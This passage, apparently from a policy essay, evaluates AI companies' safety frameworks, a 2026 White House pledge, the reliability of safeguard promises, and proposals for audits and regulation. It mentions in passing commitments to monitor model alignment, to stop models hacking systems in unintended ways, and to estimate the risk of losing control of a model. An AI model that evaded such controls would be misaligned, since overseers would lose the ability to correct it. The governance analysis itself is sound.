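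OpenAI's legal framework covers more kinds of risk than its Preparedness Framework, but much of the wording is looser. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards that reduce risks to "acceptable" levels, and applies the process to internal models only "in some cases". The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about a fairly definite line in the Preparedness Framework. If the same dispute arose now, critics would probably also have to show that OpenAI had broken the legal framework, since OpenAI has designated that document for SB 53.

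### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

While states were passing laws, the White House returned to pledges. At the end of September 2026, executives from Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

The pledge has four points. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives the first as "robust internal controls" to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and to stop them hacking systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal team empowered to ensure those controls work. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the other two concern outside assessment and an independent board-level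 committee that would review reports on the controls.

Trump called the pledge "morally binding." Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it and that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the pledge a start.

Two months is too short to measure a fair compliance rate. Anthropic's decision in November to delay a training run and improve security fits the spirit of the first point, but its chief executive had been calling for a slower pace before he signed, so the pledge may have made no difference. The pledge will be hard to score later for the same reason as the 2023 commitments, since "robust" and "empower" could describe what a company already does. The board committee should be the easiest point to check, provided the scorer also records whether the company had one before September.

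### Five questions about a single promise

A framework can contain dozens of promises of very different quality, so it makes more sense to judge the one that matters than to trust or distrust the whole document. Five questions help:

1. Is it specific enough that an outsider could show a breach?
2. Is it still in force?
3. Does anyone other than the company test it?
4. Is it costly to keep?
5. Is it backed by law?

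The table applies them to four promises.

| Promise | Specific? | In force? | Tested by others? | Costly? | Backed by law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters against help with chemical and biological weapons | Fairly | Yes | Yes, anyone can try to get past them | Yes | Doubtful |
| OpenAI's estimate of the risk of losing control of a model | Partly | Yes | No, and no estimate published for Astra | Not very | Yes |
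| Anthropic's pause if safeguards are not ready | Fairly | No, since February 2026 | – | Very | No |
| The Joint Commitment's internal team | No | Yes | Not yet | Not very | No |

The filters are the most reliable, although the law does little to support them. The second promise has the strongest legal backing of the four, but the public has no result to rely on.

Simply adding up the answers would be misleading, because a promise that is no longer in force gives no protection, however well it does on the other questions. A promise that requires a larger sacrifice from the company gives more protection if the company keeps it, but also gives the company more reason to drop it. It therefore needs outside testing or legal backing more than a promise that requires little sacrifice.

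How far to rely on the result also depends on who is relying on it. A business customer can copy a safeguard into its contract, along with the date of the framework version it read, so that a later revision does not remove the safeguard. A government can demand test results before it buys a model, and can pass laws. A citizen can do none of these things, and should give little weight to a promise that is expensive for the company to keep and that only the company checks.

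### Putting numbers on it

The steps can also be combined in a sum. Suppose a company promises a particular safeguard for any model that crosses a dangerous threshold. For the promise to protect anyone, it has to survive until such a model exists, the company has to declare honestly that the model has crossed the threshold, and it then has to apply the safeguard. With invented chances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8:

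chance that the protection holds = 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.448, or about 45 per cent

The protection fails more often than it holds, even though each step looks fairly reliable. The 0.7 may be too high. In the revisions that *Silent Revision* traced, companies weakened, removed or relocated roughly four in ten of their existing commitments, though many of these changes were minor. The calculation also assumes that the safeguard always works once the company applies it. If it works nine times in ten, the chance of protection drops to 40 per cent.

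Multiplying the three averages is correct only if the steps are independent, and they probably aren't. The protection would hold 70 per cent of the time if the other two failures happened only in the 30 per cent of cases in which the promise did not survive. It would hold only 30 per cent of the time if the failures never happened together, because the three failure rates add up to 70 per cent.

Competition is one likely reason why failures would happen together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company spends half its time in a calm market and half in a close race with competitors.

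| Market | Promise survives | Threshold declared | Safeguard applied | Protection holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Close race | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 18% |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 54% |

The three averages are the same as before, but the protection now holds 54 per cent of the time. This improvement is little comfort, because the protection holds only 18 per cent of the time in a close race, when companies are most likely to release dangerous models in a hurry.

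Success at one step can also make success at another less likely. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's old policy suggests that a strict promise makes it harder to declare honestly that a model is dangerous. If the chance of an honest declaration is only 0.6 when the promise has survived, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34 per cent.

None of these figures measures the chance that the public is safe, because a company may apply a safeguard it never promised or no longer promises, and many models will never cross the threshold.

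### Whether companies should write the rules

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht took the most pessimistic view, writing in July 2024 that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient" (quoted in Gallagher). They argued that training runs cost billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for them will not accept safety commitments that reduce their returns. In their view, even a company that cares about safety must therefore behave much like one that wants only profit, or lose its place at the frontier.

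The weakened pledges to pause are good evidence for this prediction, but not everything that has happened since fits it. Anthropic still applies costly filters, and its shares rose when it delayed its next model in November, which would be surprising if investors punished caution. The prediction works best for promises that would stop a company from competing at all.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has defended SB 53's approach. As Gallagher summarises him, technologists should take the lead because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and the fact that the law prescribes so little is arguably a strength. Anthropic's early tests for biological risk give this view some support. They proved inconclusive, and a legislature that had written them into a statute in 2023 would have been left with a law that required them.

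Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write technical standards, but denies that companies are the only alternative. In the United States, a non-profit board writes the accounting rules for public companies, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Ball's argument is strongest for tests and thresholds, which go out of date. It is much weaker for duties such as publishing results, keeping old versions available and allowing outside checks, which should not need rewriting every time the models improve.

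Hadfield and Clark propose a middle course called regulatory markets. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and competing private regulators, licensed and supervised by the government, would develop the technical methods for achieving them. This could combine speed with public authority. The danger is that AI companies would choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would need enough expertise to recognise lax regulators and withdraw their licences. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies these regulators would supervise. No such system exists yet for AI.

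Even Williams and Freund, who came to see some merit in Anthropic's rewrite, fear that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Audits and lists of changes

By September 2026 the leading companies were themselves asking for outside scrutiny. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test models before release. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require developers to include outside evaluators in their development process. Elon Musk of xAI suggested that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models.

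OpenAI also changed its position on California's SB 53, which it had once opposed, and in August asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It said the rules should go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI made the request a month after the Hugging Face attack, when it had an obvious interest in appearing cooperative, but a legal duty would bind it whatever its motive.

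Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wants standards for measurement, a way to tell the right people when a model fails, a duty to fix what the testers find and a clear division of responsibility. In the Belfer Center's study, most of the outside findings received no specific public response, which suggests that she is right to worry about what happens after the test.

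Auditors also need specific requirements to check. If the framework requires only "appropriate" safeguards, an auditor can confirm little more than that the company considered its safeguards appropriate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for regulation, warns that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even hacking and weapons-making abilities. It also says that audits will need a supply of certified assessors that does not yet exist. Illinois has until 2028 to identify auditors who could do the work.

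*Silent Revision* proposes a duty to list every material change, which would be far easier to introduce and would need no new science. Readers could then tell whether a promise is still in force, which is the second of the five questions. The duty would not make promises stronger, and a company could still remove one as long as it disclosed the removal.

All of this depends on the state laws remaining in place. Federal law can override SB 53, and Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. The Institute for Security and Technology sees a similar danger in OpenAI's proposals, because Congress could remove the state laws quickly, while the federal tests and audits meant to replace them would take years to build. In the meantime, the frameworks would be voluntary again.
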